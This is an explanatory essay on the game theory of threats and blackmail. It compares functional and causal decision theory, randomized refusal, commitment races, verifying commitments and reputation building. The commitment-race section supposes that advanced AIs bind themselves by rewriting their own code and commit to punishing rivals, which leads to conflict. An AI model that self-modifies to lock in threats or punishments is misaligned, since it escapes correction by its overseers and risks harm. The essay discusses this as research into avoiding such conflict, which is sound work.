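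The same test applies to threateners who ignore predictions. If 5% of the people who might threaten Bob do so regardless of what they expect him to do, and the other 95% predict him perfectly, refusing costs him $500 on average and paying costs him $1,000. If 12% threaten him regardless, refusing costs $1,200, more than paying. In Mechanical Blackmail, paying is the better policy if slightly more than one person in a thousand threatens regardless.

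When both sides have limited computation, highly accurate predictions are hard to make and hard to verify. Alice can't simulate Bob's mind herself, so she has to guess from his job, his manner and what he did last time. Bob can't easily find out how good her guesses are. For example, a predictor who is wrong 0.2% of the time, twice the error rate that the target of Mechanical Blackmail can tolerate, still has a 14% chance of making a thousand correct predictions in a row.

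Bob may also fail to follow his own policy. Suppose he means to refuse but panics and pays 8% of the time. If Alice always follows through on her threats, she still loses money by threatening him, because he would have to pay one time in three for her to break even. If she follows through only 12% of the time, she breaks even when he pays 5.7% of the time, so his lapses make threatening him profitable.

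### Objections from someone already holding the letter

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, describes a blackmailer who demands only $1. You have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a single payment would keep it secret. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible. You are certain that nothing like this will ever happen to you again, so refusing would not build a reputation. An FDT agent refuses because blackmailers seldom approach people who refuse. Schwarz calls this insane, since the blackmailer has already approached you and you can no longer choose a life in which she did not.

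Bob is unlikely to meet a case this odd. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, an FDT agent refuses to pay the $1 only when the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than about one refuser in a million, so it would pay any human blackmailer. But the objection is to the principle, and MacAskill argues for it in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* using a case in which the predictor is even more accurate.

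An agent who is alone in the universe must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in Left because she expected the agent to take Right, and would have left it out if she had expected the agent to take Left. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) takes Left and burns, because agents disposed to take Left almost always find no bomb there and save $100. MacAskill thinks this choice breaks a basic rule he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that if you know for certain what each option will bring, you should take the one that brings the most.

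Abram Demski, who defends theories of this kind, replied in a comment on MacAskill's critique that the person with the bomb is like a gambler who took a bet at a trillion trillion to one in her favour and lost. She was unlucky, but the problem's stated probabilities still make Left the better policy. A commenter on Schwarz's post made much the same point about blackmail, arguing that the situations in which refusers do worse are rarer than those in which they do better. Schwarz accepted that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but denied that this is the right test. He would compare how agents do in the decisions they actually face, however they came to face them, though he conceded that he could not prove this test was the right one.

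Other defenders of FDT say that when Bob reads the letter, he can't be sure he is the real target. If Alice predicts people by simulating them in detail, he may be the simulation, and by refusing he would stop her from threatening the real Bob. When a reader quoted a similar argument to Schwarz, he replied that he was quite sure he was real. A commenter on MacAskill's critique points out that a simulated Bob who cares only about himself has no reason to protect the real one. His choice matters to him only if he is real, and in that case he does better to pay. The argument also fails if Alice is guessing from Bob's job and manner, because then there is no simulation he could be.

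Crude predictors are a problem for FDT in general. Suppose a predictor relies on a finding that Scots tend to choose one way and the English another. She isn't running anything like the agent's algorithm, so on MacAskill's reading an FDT agent should treat her accuracy as a mere correlation and decide as a CDT agent would, which for Bob means paying. Demski agreed that it is unclear whether an agent should treat such a weak prediction as depending on its choice, but thought there might be a partial connection. Suppose a tenth of Bob's neighbours share whatever upbringing leads him to refuse. If he imagines deciding differently, he has to imagine that they do too, but that might not be enough to change what Alice expects of the town.

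To settle such cases, FDT would need an account of what else would be different if a decision algorithm gave a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares leave this as an open problem. Schwarz doubts that it can be solved in the way they want, because the supposition is mathematically false and anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) concludes that the theory is too underspecified to give real recommendations. Demski answers that UDT is well defined for games with a single player, which covers the bomb. He admits that this does not settle games with several players, which include extortion.

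Before the threat arrives, the two camps mostly agree. A CDT agent who sees blackmail coming will bind itself to refuse if it can. MacAskill prefers a "global" version of CDT, which judges characters and rules, as well as acts, by their effects. On this view, it can be right to become a person who refuses blackmail even though each refusal is a mistake. Schwarz would build a CDT agent with a sense of pride. If giving in to Alice felt worse to Bob than losing $9,000, he would refuse even when sure she would carry out her threat, because he would prefer the outcome. Schwarz has since placed FDT in a family of theories on which agents should choose the acts that successful agents are disposed to choose.

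They still disagree about a person who never committed in advance to refuse and has now received the letter. Bob can avoid that position by deciding early, if he will stick to his decision. MacAskill adds that the best procedure for an actual agent depends on its environment and computing resources, and will be much messier than CDT, EDT or FDT.

### Refusing only as often as necessary

If Bob always refuses, he can suffer large losses when someone threatens him anyway. He can sometimes do better with graded refusal, giving in occasionally but too rarely for the threatener to gain from the threat on average.

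A simple example is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder some share of $10. If the responder accepts, they divide the money that way, and if he rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A responder who accepts everything will get very little from a proposer who knows this. One who rejects everything below $5 gives proposers a reason to offer $5, but he gets nothing whenever one offers $4, even if she thought $4 was fair.

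A graded responder accepts $4 with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer keeps $6 if he accepts, so she expects slightly less than the $5 she would get from an even split. He gets about $3.33 on average, instead of the nothing he would get by always refusing. If she offers $1, she would keep $9, so he accepts with a probability just under 5/9. In general, he accepts an offer of x dollars with a probability a little below 5/(10 − x). The gap below this limit should widen as the offers get worse, because otherwise a proposer who has already decided to offer less than half loses nothing more by offering $1.

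The fair point is different for a threat. Alice would have gained nothing by leaving Bob alone, so threatening him should also earn her nothing on average. Bob can therefore pay at most as often as she needs to break even, which is one time in three if she always carries out her threat when he refuses.

Alice no longer has to predict what Bob will do on the day, only how often he pays. If she misjudges him and threatens him anyway, he loses about $7,000 on average instead of $10,000. The improvement is much larger in Mechanical Blackmail, because publication costs the blackmailer $1,000,000 too:

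| | Alice and Bob | Mechanical Blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rate of paying that leaves the threatener no profit | 33% | 99.9% |
| Target's loss per threat if he always refuses | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Target's average loss per threat under graded refusal | $7,000 | $2,000 |
| Accuracy at which always refusing beats always paying | 91% | 99.9% |
| Accuracy at which graded refusal beats always paying | 87.5% | 67% |

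The target of Mechanical Blackmail can pay 999 times in 1,000 and still leave the blackmailer with a loss, because the blackmailer loses more from the one refusal than she gains from all the payments. A policy that made sense only against a nearly perfect predictor now makes sense against one who is right two times out of three.

Alice can remove most of Bob's gain from graded refusal by bluffing more. If she follows through only 12% of the time, Bob can pay no more than 5.7% of the time without making her threats profitable. If he pays that often, he loses an average of $1,189 per threat, compared with $1,200 if he always refuses. Graded refusal helps a target most when the threatener is very likely to carry out the threat and doing so is very expensive for her.

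### Fairness, hidden costs and stubborn opponents

The ultimatum rule works without any agreement about what is fair, but some deals fail when the two sides disagree. If the proposer sincerely believes that she deserves $6, slightly more than one deal in six fails. If she believes that she deserves $9, more than four in nine fail. She can't gain by exaggerating, because each of these demands earns her a little under $5 on average. In negotiations with many terms, sincere views of fairness may differ so much that refusing unfair offers with some probability wastes nearly as much as always refusing them. The responder could reduce the waste by moving his idea of fairness towards the offers he keeps receiving, but a proposer who noticed this could train him to accept less by offering less.

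This matters little in the case of Alice's button, because hardly anyone would say she deserves a share of Bob's money. It matters more in a dispute like the firefighters' strike, where each side would apply the rule against the other.

Bob has a bigger problem when he doesn't know what pressing the button costs Alice, because that cost determines how often he can pay without making threats profitable. If he knows only that it is between $100 and $1,000, the limit could be anywhere from 9% to 50%. Paying one time in three would let any threatener whose cost is below $500 profit. To be safe, he must pay less than 9% of the time, and then a threat that arrives anyway costs him almost $9,200 on average. He therefore loses most of what graded refusal could have saved him if he had known Alice's cost. A target who knows nothing about the threatener's costs has to refuse every time to be sure of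 not rewarding threats.

That advice goes badly wrong if the cost is below zero, meaning that the threatener gains by carrying out the threat. A landlord who threatens to evict a tenant for not paying rent may gain by the eviction, since she can let the flat to someone else, so refusing to pay doesn't deter her. The same is true if Alice enjoys destroying Bob's money enough to press the button with no prospect of payment. Bob should refuse nearly every time if her cost is slightly above zero, but pay if it is slightly below. A difference of a few dollars that he can't observe therefore reverses his best policy, which gives every threatener a reason to act as if she would enjoy carrying out the threat.

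Defenders of refusal say Bob should consider why Alice is spiteful or deaf to argument. If she made herself that way because people give in to such threateners, he should refuse, since giving in is what makes it worthwhile. If she would have been that way anyway, he should give in, just as he would get out of the way of a boulder rolling towards his car. The distinction makes sense in principle, but Bob would have to work out how Alice came to be this way before her deadline, and he may have no evidence about it. Alice could equally ask why Bob has become deaf to threats, so the test does not settle which of them should yield when both have committed themselves.

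An opponent who always demands $9 of the $10, whatever the responder does, raises the same question in its simplest form. A responder who takes the best he can get from her accepts $1, and she gets more than any fair-minded player would. Against a graded responder, she averages just under $5 and he averages about 56 cents. He gives up 44 cents per game compared with accepting every time, and if nothing can change her demand, he gets nothing from her in return. The sacrifice makes sense only if it discourages other people from committing to demands like hers.

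Refusing with some probability may not discourage stubborn opponents much. Because the responder accepts as often as he can without rewarding her, an opponent's stubbornness costs her only a few cents, and a few responders who accept anything can make it profitable again. If one responder in ten does, an opponent who always demands $9 averages about $5.40, which is more than she would get by being fair. The other responders would have to cut their acceptance rate from 56% to below 51% to remove her advantage. With threats, if more than a third of Alice's targets always pay and she can't tell them from the rest, she makes money even if everyone else always refuses.

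Alice must also be able to estimate how often Bob pays. If she sees him pay once, she can't tell whether he pays a third of the time or always. Suppose his true rate is 30%, which is below her break-even rate, and she knows how he answered ten earlier threats. There is a 35% chance that he paid at least four of them, which would lead her to think that threatening him is profitable. Bob therefore needs a margin for error, as Alice did when she chose how often to follow through. If he pays only 10% of the time, the chance that she is misled falls to about 1%, but each threat that does arrive costs him $9,100 on average.

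He also has to follow the result of the roll. Two times out of three, that means refusing and losing $10,000 when he could still pay $1,000, and he will be tempted to roll again. He is then in the same position as someone who resolved always to refuse, and a CDT agent would pay. If he does roll again, and Alice can foresee it, his real probability of paying is higher than the one he announced. He would do better with a device that rolls once and then makes or blocks the payment automatically, as long as Alice learns of it before she makes her threat.

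## Racing to commit first

Alice can bind herself too. If she makes her $600 deposit and Bob learns of it before setting up his device, his best choice is to pay her. If he sets up his device first and she learns of it, her best choice is to leave him alone. But if each acts before learning what the other has done, his device blocks the payment and she presses the button to save her deposit, which leaves her with $9,500 and him with nothing.

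Each may still think the gamble is worthwhile. Committing blind gains Alice $1,000 if Bob is still free to pay and loses her $500 if he is not, so she should do it if she thinks the chance that he is free is more than one in three. If Bob expects her to threaten him sooner or later, committing blind saves him $1,000 if he commits first and costs him an extra $9,000 if she already has, so he should do it if he thinks the chance that she has is less than 10%. Both can reasonably hold these beliefs at the same time.

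### How a race starts

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how agents get into this position. It concerns agents that consider only the expected consequences of their options and ignore how those options came about, such as the agents that paid in Mechanical Blackmail.

Such an agent chooses the best response to whatever others have already committed to. If Alice has committed to pressing the button unless Bob pays, his best option is to pay. Anyone who knows that Bob reasons this way can gain by committing before he does, which gives Bob a reason to commit first. Kokotajlo calls these agents both "bullies" and "cowards". Because each agent wants to be first, it commits before it has thought enough about what to commit to, and the agents' commitments may be incompatible.

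Alice's advantage from committing depends on what Bob knows or predicts when he decides, not on who acts first. If Alice makes her deposit on Monday and Bob sets up his device on Tuesday without having heard of it, she gains nothing from acting earlier. Bob could also give in to a deposit she has not made yet, if he has worked out that she will make it.

Reputation often limits such races. A child who hands over his lunch money can expect the bully to come back for more, so he has a reason to refuse. Kokotajlo thinks this reason can be too weak when the stakes are very high, and that committing first can be an advantage even in repeated games.

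### Chicken and the 60% demand

His simplest example is Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. With illustrative payoffs, the first driver's listed first, the game is:

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| First driver goes straight | 10, −10 | −100, −100 |

A driver can commit to going straight by throwing her steering wheel out of the window. If the other driver sees this in time, he swerves. Suppose both drivers try to be first, and 8% of the time both throw out their wheels before either notices, so they crash and each gets −100. The rest of the time, each is equally likely to get 10 or −10, so each driver averages −8. A driver who didn't race would always have to swerve and get −10. Both therefore keep racing, although both would get 0 if neither threw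 out a wheel. Racing stops being worthwhile only when the chance of a crash reaches 10%.

The same thing can happen in bargaining. Suppose two agents are dividing a resource, and each can send a delegate instructed to demand 60% and accept nothing less. Each side needs a day to verify what the other has done. If both send their delegates on the same day, the demands add up to 120%, and neither side gets anything.

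Suppose each side can lock in a demand for 60%, and both get nothing if both do so. An agent that waits gets 40% if the other side has locked in and, we assume, 50% if it has not. Compared with waiting, locking in without looking loses 40 points if the other side has locked in and gains 10 if it has not, so it is worthwhile if the other side is less than 20% likely to have locked in. Larger demands strengthen the incentive to commit first. If both sides are considering a demand for 90%, an agent that waits may get only 10%, so it has little to lose from a collision. It should then lock in its own demand unless the other side is more than 80% likely to have done so. If a collision also took away a further 50 points from each side, these thresholds would fall to 10% and 40%.

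Agents can end up in conflict even if neither wants more than it considers fair. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AIs that each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them, but define bullying differently. The first objects to demands above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The second uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. If they are dividing $100 and the first AI has no use for more than $60, the Nash solution gives each of them $50, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first $37.50 and the second $62.50. The first AI therefore insists on $50 and the second on $62.50, which adds up to $112.50, and each regards the other as the bully.

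### Why more thinking can hurt

A bounded agent has to decide when to stop thinking and commit, and what it learns by thinking longer can weaken its position.

Bob could protect himself from some threats by making it obvious that he never opens his letters. That does not help if he can work out the threat for himself. Suppose he thinks through Alice's incentives, concludes that she must already have committed to the threat, and pays because that is now his best option. If Alice can predict that he will reason this way, she has a reason to commit. Bob would have done better to stop thinking earlier and commit to refusing, provided that Alice found out before she committed.

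Thinking longer would also have helped him choose a better commitment and avoid a collision, so he faces a trade-off. He cannot escape it by learning everything and then ignoring whatever weakens his position. If he uses what he has learned to decide what to ignore, Alice can still influence him through that knowledge, and if he decides beforehand, he is again committing in ignorance. Kokotajlo compares the situation to the centipede game because both sides would gain if both waited and learned more, but each gains by moving a little sooner than the other.

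Oddly, this means the weaker reasoner can win. A program that always goes straight takes no account of its opponent, so nothing the opponent does can influence it. A far more capable driver who reads the program and chooses the best response will swerve. Some people conclude that the capable driver's reasoning must be flawed.

### Would better reasoners avoid the race?

Agents that follow updateless decision theory can learn about an opponent's commitment without letting it change what they do, but DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that this does not solve the problem when both agents are updateless. If neither lets the other's demand affect its own, they are in effect playing Chicken without seeing each other's moves. With the payoffs above, each goes straight if its initial beliefs gave the other less than a 10% chance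 of going straight, so two agents that both started at 5% will crash.

DiGiovanni accepts that an agent can avoid some mistakes through updateless reasoning, by asking what a wiser version of its past self would have committed to. This could prevent the clash between the two AIs with different ideas of bullying, if they clashed only because neither had thought of the other's rule. It does not help if each understands both rules and still wants the larger share.

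The contrary view is that only foolish agents get caught in these races. In the ultimatum game, the graded responder accepts low offers too rarely for them to be worth making, no matter how early the proposer commits to them. The proposer gains nothing by hurrying, so if she is capable enough, she will realise this and make a fair offer.

DiGiovanni answers that this assumes the proposer chose her offer in response to the responder's policy. If she is racing to commit, each chose without looking at the other's choice, and she may have thought he would probably accept anything. In that case, fair policies prevent conflict only if nearly everyone adopts them, which DiGiovanni doubts will happen. Agents may have to commit before they are very capable. Even if they agree on a decision theory, they may model the situation differently or notice different evidence. The best way to bargain also depends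 on the other party, so agents with different histories may learn different methods.

More intelligence may not be enough to prevent conflict either. It helps with problems posed by nature, but in bargaining the other side may be getting cleverer too. A Go player who improves will find it no easier to beat a copy of herself. DiGiovanni still expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but he thinks the usual arguments for this are too confident.

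Kokotajlo is also unsure how serious the problem is. He considers the objection that people rarely get into ruinous fights over threats, and replies that people are bad at binding themselves, whereas an AI might do it by changing its own code. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but fortunately she could not commit to it.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could resist this kind of influence by not simulating its opponent until it had committed. Within days, the author added a note reporting a potentially fatal flaw. The paper now claims only that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster. The optimists plausibly explain how to treat a stubborn opponent, but they have not shown that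 she would have foreseen this treatment before she committed.

### Showing a commitment to the other side

A commitment that the other side cannot verify may not deter anyone, but it can still cause a collision. How much the other side has to check depends on the form of the commitment.

One form is cryptographic. Halpern and colleagues describe a game in which the first player secretly chooses one of two alternatives and seals her choice in an envelope. The second player then makes his own choice, and the first player either opens the envelope or destroys it. She wins only if she opens it and the choices differ. An encrypted string, like the one Bob could not read, can replace the envelope, and the first player later opens it by sending a key. The string must also bind her to her choice, so that no key can make it reveal the other one.

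Bob, the second player, only has to check that the key fits the string. A match proves what Alice chose and that she chose it before he did, but not that she will act on it. Alice can't scare Bob into paying with a commitment he can't read, so she has to send the key before he answers. He still has to find out whether anything will make her carry out the threat.

Alternatively, Alice could let a program decide and show Bob its source code. DiGiovanni describes a program for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The program cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. To rely on it, the other player must verify that this code will actually run and understand what it will do.

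Understanding another agent's program may be impossible, because no general method can determine how every program will behave. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, point out that a threatener can avoid this difficulty by demanding that her target adopt one exact program. Her program then only has to compare two texts, but it will reject a program that behaves identically and differs by one character. DiGiovanni mentions less brittle methods, including programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other will cooperate.

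Alice could also hand the decision to a delegate with fixed instructions. Bob would then have to check what the instructions are, whether the delegate will obey them, and whether Alice can still change them. Landis and Schwartzbach give the example of the British prime minister's letters of last resort, which contain orders for submarine commanders to follow if a nuclear strike has destroyed the government. By then the prime minister probably can't change the orders. But the letters are secret, so an enemy can be deterred only by the possibility that they order retaliation.

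Smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain, are easier to check. Their code is generally public, and their creators no longer control them once they are running. But a contract can act only on what it controls. It could confiscate Alice's deposit if she backed down, but it could press her button only if someone had connected the button to the contract, and Bob would then have to check that connection.

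### Games that commitments cannot change

Landis and Schwartzbach study what happens when players can make "absolute" commitments, which are irrevocable and can depend on what the other players commit to. In their simplest example, one player decides whether to give a coin to the other, who then decides whether to trigger nuclear annihilation. By backward induction, the first player keeps the coin. But if the second player can commit beforehand to triggering annihilation unless she gets the coin, the first player gives it to her.

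In a game like this, the player who commits first can force any outcome that the other player prefers to something she can threaten. With the coin, she can force every outcome except annihilation. With the button, Alice could demand almost all of Bob's $10,000.

Which side benefits can depend on who commits first. Suppose an enemy can read the prime minister's letters and has already ordered its submarines to attack if the letters call for retaliation. She must then either provoke an attack by ordering retaliation or leave Britain vulnerable by forbidding it. If she had committed first, she could have announced that Britain would renounce retaliation if its enemies did the same, and would otherwise attack them pre-emptively. Its enemies would then have had to give in.

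Landis and Schwartzbach call a game "Stackelberg resilient" if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when players can make absolute commitments, in any order. For example, a game is resilient if its equilibrium is already every player's favourite outcome. A computer can check for resilience efficiently in two-player games where everyone sees every move, but the general problem is intractable. Even with three players, some hidden moves and only one player able to commit, it is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is efficient in all cases. Players with limited computation may therefore be unable to tell whether they could gain anything by committing first.

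If a game is resilient when a given number of players can commit, it is also resilient when fewer can, so its designer does not need to check the smaller numbers separately. But designers cannot rely on intuition to judge whether a game is resilient. Landis and Schwartzbach analyse two escrow systems that both hold a buyer's payment until a sale is complete. One is resilient, but in the other the seller can commit to a strategy that forces the buyer to falsely deny receiving the goods and lose his deposit.

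In this model, players commit one at a time and see every earlier commitment, so commitments never conflict. The model measures how much a player can gain by going first. If a game is resilient, nobody has a reason to race to commit. The game with Alice's button is not resilient, so Bob needs some other protection.

### Slowing the race down

One proposal, the boomerang protocol, would make every commitment provisional for a fixed period. Before the period ends, each player decides whether to keep or withdraw the commitment and submits that decision encrypted. Players reveal their decisions only after the period ends. A player may make his decision depend on another player's only if his own period ends later.

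Suppose the period is one minute and the drivers in Chicken are three minutes apart. Alice throws out her wheel after one second. Bob doesn't notice and throws out his a second later. Normally they would then be certain to crash. Under the protocol, Alice can submit a decision to keep her commitment, and Bob can submit a decision to withdraw his if she keeps hers. Bob then swerves and gets −10 instead of the −100 each would have got in a crash.

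The protocol works only if people cannot make equally credible commitments elsewhere, and anyone who is good at bullying has a reason to make them. Bob might also refuse to withdraw, to gain a reputation for ruthlessness. The protocol still rewards whoever commits first. If Alice registers her threat before Bob registers his refusal, the protocol prevents the collision by making Bob give way, and Alice gets her $1,000. To avoid this, Bob would have to register a general refusal before he had ever heard of her.

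Making commitments conditional on each other avoids this bias towards speed. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian et al., 2025) proposes a procedure in which every agent announces what it intends to do, sees the other announcements, and then decides whether to commit. The plan binds them only if they all commit; otherwise, each is free to act as it likes. In the prisoner's dilemma, this makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium. Agents do not have to reveal their source code or their whole strategy, as some earlier schemes required, and they avoid the endless regress in which my commitment depends on yours, which depends on mine. In the paper's experiments, learning agents that used the procedure cooperated more successfully than agents trained by several other methods.

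Alice could not use this procedure to threaten Bob, because he would simply decline to commit. But it would not stop her from binding herself another way. The procedure also helps less in Chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so both have a reason to commit. In Chicken, they may agree that they should not crash but disagree about who should swerve.

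A third proposal is to reward opponents for having cooperative policies. A driver could offer to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which gives each side 0 on average. If he finds that his opponent has already committed to going straight, he goes straight too with a probability just high enough that she would have done better to accept the coin toss. With the payoffs above, that probability is slightly more than 9%, and at 10% she averages −1 instead of 0. A driver with this policy has less to fear from learning about her commitment, and he wants her to learn about his policy.

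He does badly under this policy if she commits anyway, averaging −19, compared with −10 if he always swerved. The policy also requires them to agree that a coin toss is fair. And if she committed without looking at his policy, it could not have deterred her. When nobody can prevent a collision, the remaining option is to make it less harmful. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies "safe Pareto improvements", which are meant to do this.

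## Building a reputation for refusing

If Bob expects to face many threateners, he may be able to protect himself without a device that blocks payments. He could refuse the first few demands, accept the losses, and hope that later threateners hear he refused and leave him alone. In 1978 Reinhard Selten argued that this should not work among people who reason perfectly. Economists call this puzzle the chain store paradox.

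### The chain store paradox

Selten imagined a chain with shops in 20 towns. In one town after another, a local competitor decides whether to open a shop. If the competitor does, the chain either shares the market or starts a price war that hurts them both.

The same game describes a target who faces a series of threateners. Suppose 20 people like Alice approach Bob one at a time, and each has seen how he answered the earlier ones. Each can leave him alone or demand $1,000, and each has bound herself to press her button if he refuses. Pressing it costs her $1,000 and destroys $1,500 of Bob's money, which is less than Alice's original button would destroy.

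Once a threat has arrived, refusing costs Bob $500 more than paying. He would still come out ahead if refusing deterred even one later threatener. But nobody comes after the 20th, so he pays her. He will pay the 20th however he answers the 19th, so he has no reason to refuse the 19th either, and she knows this. The same reasoning applies to every earlier threatener, so all 20 threaten him and he pays $20,000 in total.

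Now suppose he plans to refuse the first 17 and pay the last three. If the first 17 believe him, he loses only $3,000. Even if 11 of them test him before the rest give up, he loses $19,500, which is still less than he would lose by paying everyone.

Selten said that he would follow the second plan himself. *A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox* (Kaneko and Ishikawa, 2023) quotes his impression that mathematically trained people accept the induction as valid but "refuse to accept it as a guide to practical behavior". Selten explained this by saying that people make decisions at three levels. At the level of routine, Bob does what has worked in similar situations before. At the level of imagination, he pictures how later threateners would react to each answer. At the level of reasoning, he states his assumptions and works out what follows from them. Only the level of reasoning uses backward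 induction. The levels can give different answers, and Selten thought that people choose between them by routine, according to which has served them well, so Bob can understand every step of the induction and still refuse.

Kaneko and Ishikawa develop a related idea for the centipede game. In their example with 100 moves, backward induction leads the first player to stop at once, so each player gets 2, although both would get about 200 if they went on to the end. In their theory, players with limited ability cannot always rank two payoffs, and far from the start they keep doing what they have done unless they have a reason to change. If both players have high ability, the first still stops at once. Under certain conditions on the payoffs, if at least one player has low ability, the game runs to the last move, and both players end up with far more money than two players of high ability would.

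In 1980, Rosenthal proposed a simpler departure. He thought each player should assign a probability to every later choice and then decide as if facing a one-player problem. By this reasoning, Bob should refuse the first threat if he thinks there is more than a 2.6% chance that refusing will scare off the other 19, because he would be risking $500 to save $19,000. A bounded agent can easily follow this advice, but it doesn't explain how to estimate that chance.

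### How a small doubt restores deterrence

Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982) explains where that probability could come from. In their model, the threateners think there is a small chance that Bob is stubborn, meaning that he would rather suffer the harm than pay. Suppose he is ordinary. If he ever pays, everyone learns this, and the induction applies to all the threats that remain. Paying saves him $500 now but exposes him to every later threatener. When many encounters remain, he does better to refuse, as a stubborn person would. The threateners can foresee this, so they leave him alone.

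Let n be the number of encounters left, including the current one, and let b be the probability of refusal at which a threat just breaks even. (It equals one minus the break-even compliance rate.) A threatener stays away if

probability that Bob is stubborn > bⁿ.

In the example b is 0.5, because a threatener gains $1,000 if he pays and loses $1,000 if he refuses. She will threaten him only if she thinks there is at least a 50% chance that he will pay. A stubborn person would certainly refuse, and she thought a refusal at most 50% likely, so if he refuses, the probability that he is stubborn at least doubles. That probability starts at one in 1,000, so it can double only about ten times before it reaches certainty. Only about the last ten threateners can therefore have any reason to threaten him, however long the series is.

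If the prior is one in 1,000, a threatener stays away when ten encounters remain, because the prior is just above the limit of 0.5¹⁰, or one in 1,024. With nine left, the limit rises to one in 512, which is above the prior, so she makes the threat. Kreps and Wilson put the boundary at "more than ten" encounters because only then would an ordinary Bob be certain to refuse. With exactly ten left, he would refuse about 51% of the time, just enough to keep her away.

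With 20 threateners, the first 11 leave Bob alone. The 12th expects him to pay with a probability of 74%. If he does, he also pays the other eight. If he refuses, the probability that he is stubborn rises to one in 256, and the 13th is indifferent between threatening him and leaving him alone. On average, the last nine encounters cost him $9,000, which is what he would have lost by paying each time. He would lose the same amount with 1,000 threateners, because the first 991 would stay away.

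How many encounters he needs depends strongly on the threateners' costs:

| Threateners' behaviour | Break-even compliance rate | Encounters needed if the chance that Bob is stubborn is 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing costs $1,000, and they always follow through | 50% | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Pressing costs $500, and they always follow through | 33% | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Pressing costs $500, and they follow through 12% of the time | 5.7% | 40 | 80 | 119 |

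The last row uses Alice's original $10,000 button because Bob would refuse to pay $1,000 to avoid a 12% chance of losing $1,500. Threateners who mostly bluff are much harder to deter because they lose little when Bob refuses.

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts published a similar explanation in the same issue of the journal. They also showed that it can work even if every threatener knows that Bob is ordinary. If a threatener is unsure whether the others know it, she can expect him to refuse her in order to impress them. Selten's induction works only if everyone knows that Bob is ordinary, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end, which will rarely be the case when people have limited information.

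The result depends on how later threateners interpret a refusal. Kreps and Wilson describe an equilibrium with two encounters left in which even a stubborn Bob pays the first threatener, because the second would take a refusal as a sign that he is ordinary. They set such equilibria aside as not very sensible and assume that refusing never makes Bob look weaker.

### When the threatener has a reputation too

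Alice can use the same method against a series of targets. Suppose they think there is a small chance that she is spiteful and always presses the button after a refusal. By the same formula, a target pays if that chance exceeds (D/H)ⁿ, where n is the number of targets she has left. With her original button, D/H is 10%, so a one in 1,000 chance is enough to make targets pay while she has at least four left. Bob needed 18 encounters to deter people with her costs. A target who tests Alice risks a net loss of $9,000 to save $1,000, whereas a threatener who tests Bob risks $500 to gain $1,000. The side that can do more damage to anyone who doubts it can therefore build a reputation more easily.

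Kreps and Wilson also consider a single threatener who repeatedly threatens the same target, Bob, when neither is sure whether the other is bluffing. Some threateners gain from making a threat even if Bob refuses. An ordinary threatener can pretend to be one of them, while an ordinary Bob pretends to be stubborn. In each round, each side gives in with a small probability and otherwise holds out. Both can lose money for many rounds, even if each was almost certain at the start that the other was bluffing. Kreps and Wilson compare this to an auction won by the player prepared to hold out longer.

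### What a reputation depends on

Bob's reputation for refusing can deter later threats only if threateners find out that he refused, remember it, and recognise him when they choose a target. Bob must also expect enough further threats to make refusing worthwhile.

If Bob can pay secretly, he can give in without losing his reputation, so he has no reason to refuse. Threateners who understand this will ignore his record of refusing. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, notes that the official policy of the United States in the 1980s was to make no concessions. Yet it secretly sold arms to Iran in return for help in freeing hostages held by groups in Lebanon. Threateners also suspect those who really do refuse. Jenkins reports that when governments rescued hostages, terrorists elsewhere chose to believe that the rescue was a cover for a payment.

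Anonymity has a similar effect. If Alice sends the same letter to 100 people and cannot tell them apart, Bob's refusal lowers the share who pay by at most one percentage point. He bears the whole loss from refusing, while the other 99 share nearly all of the benefit.

How much threateners remember matters less if Bob's rule is simple. Muthukumar and Sahai found that random rules lose their value when observers see only a few past choices. This would apply to Bob if he refused 80% of the time, because a threatener who happened to see him pay in two of three encounters would think he was easy to extort. If he always refuses, a threatener will see only refusals, however few of his past choices they observe.

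Building a reputation for refusing is hardest to justify when the threatened loss is very large. With Alice's original button, refusing costs Bob $9,000 more than paying, and each threat he deters saves him $1,000, so he must deter more than nine later threats to come out ahead. Kreps and Wilson analyze the case where the target values the future less than the present. With these numbers, if Bob values each encounter less than 90% as much as the one before, deterring every later threat would not make up for refusing once, so an ordinary Bob pays the first threatener. In Mechanical Blackmail the threshold is 99.9%. If a threat could kill Bob or bankrupt him for good, refusing cannot be an investment in his reputation, because he would not be able to benefit from it later.

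### Why a kidnapper must seem both dangerous and reliable

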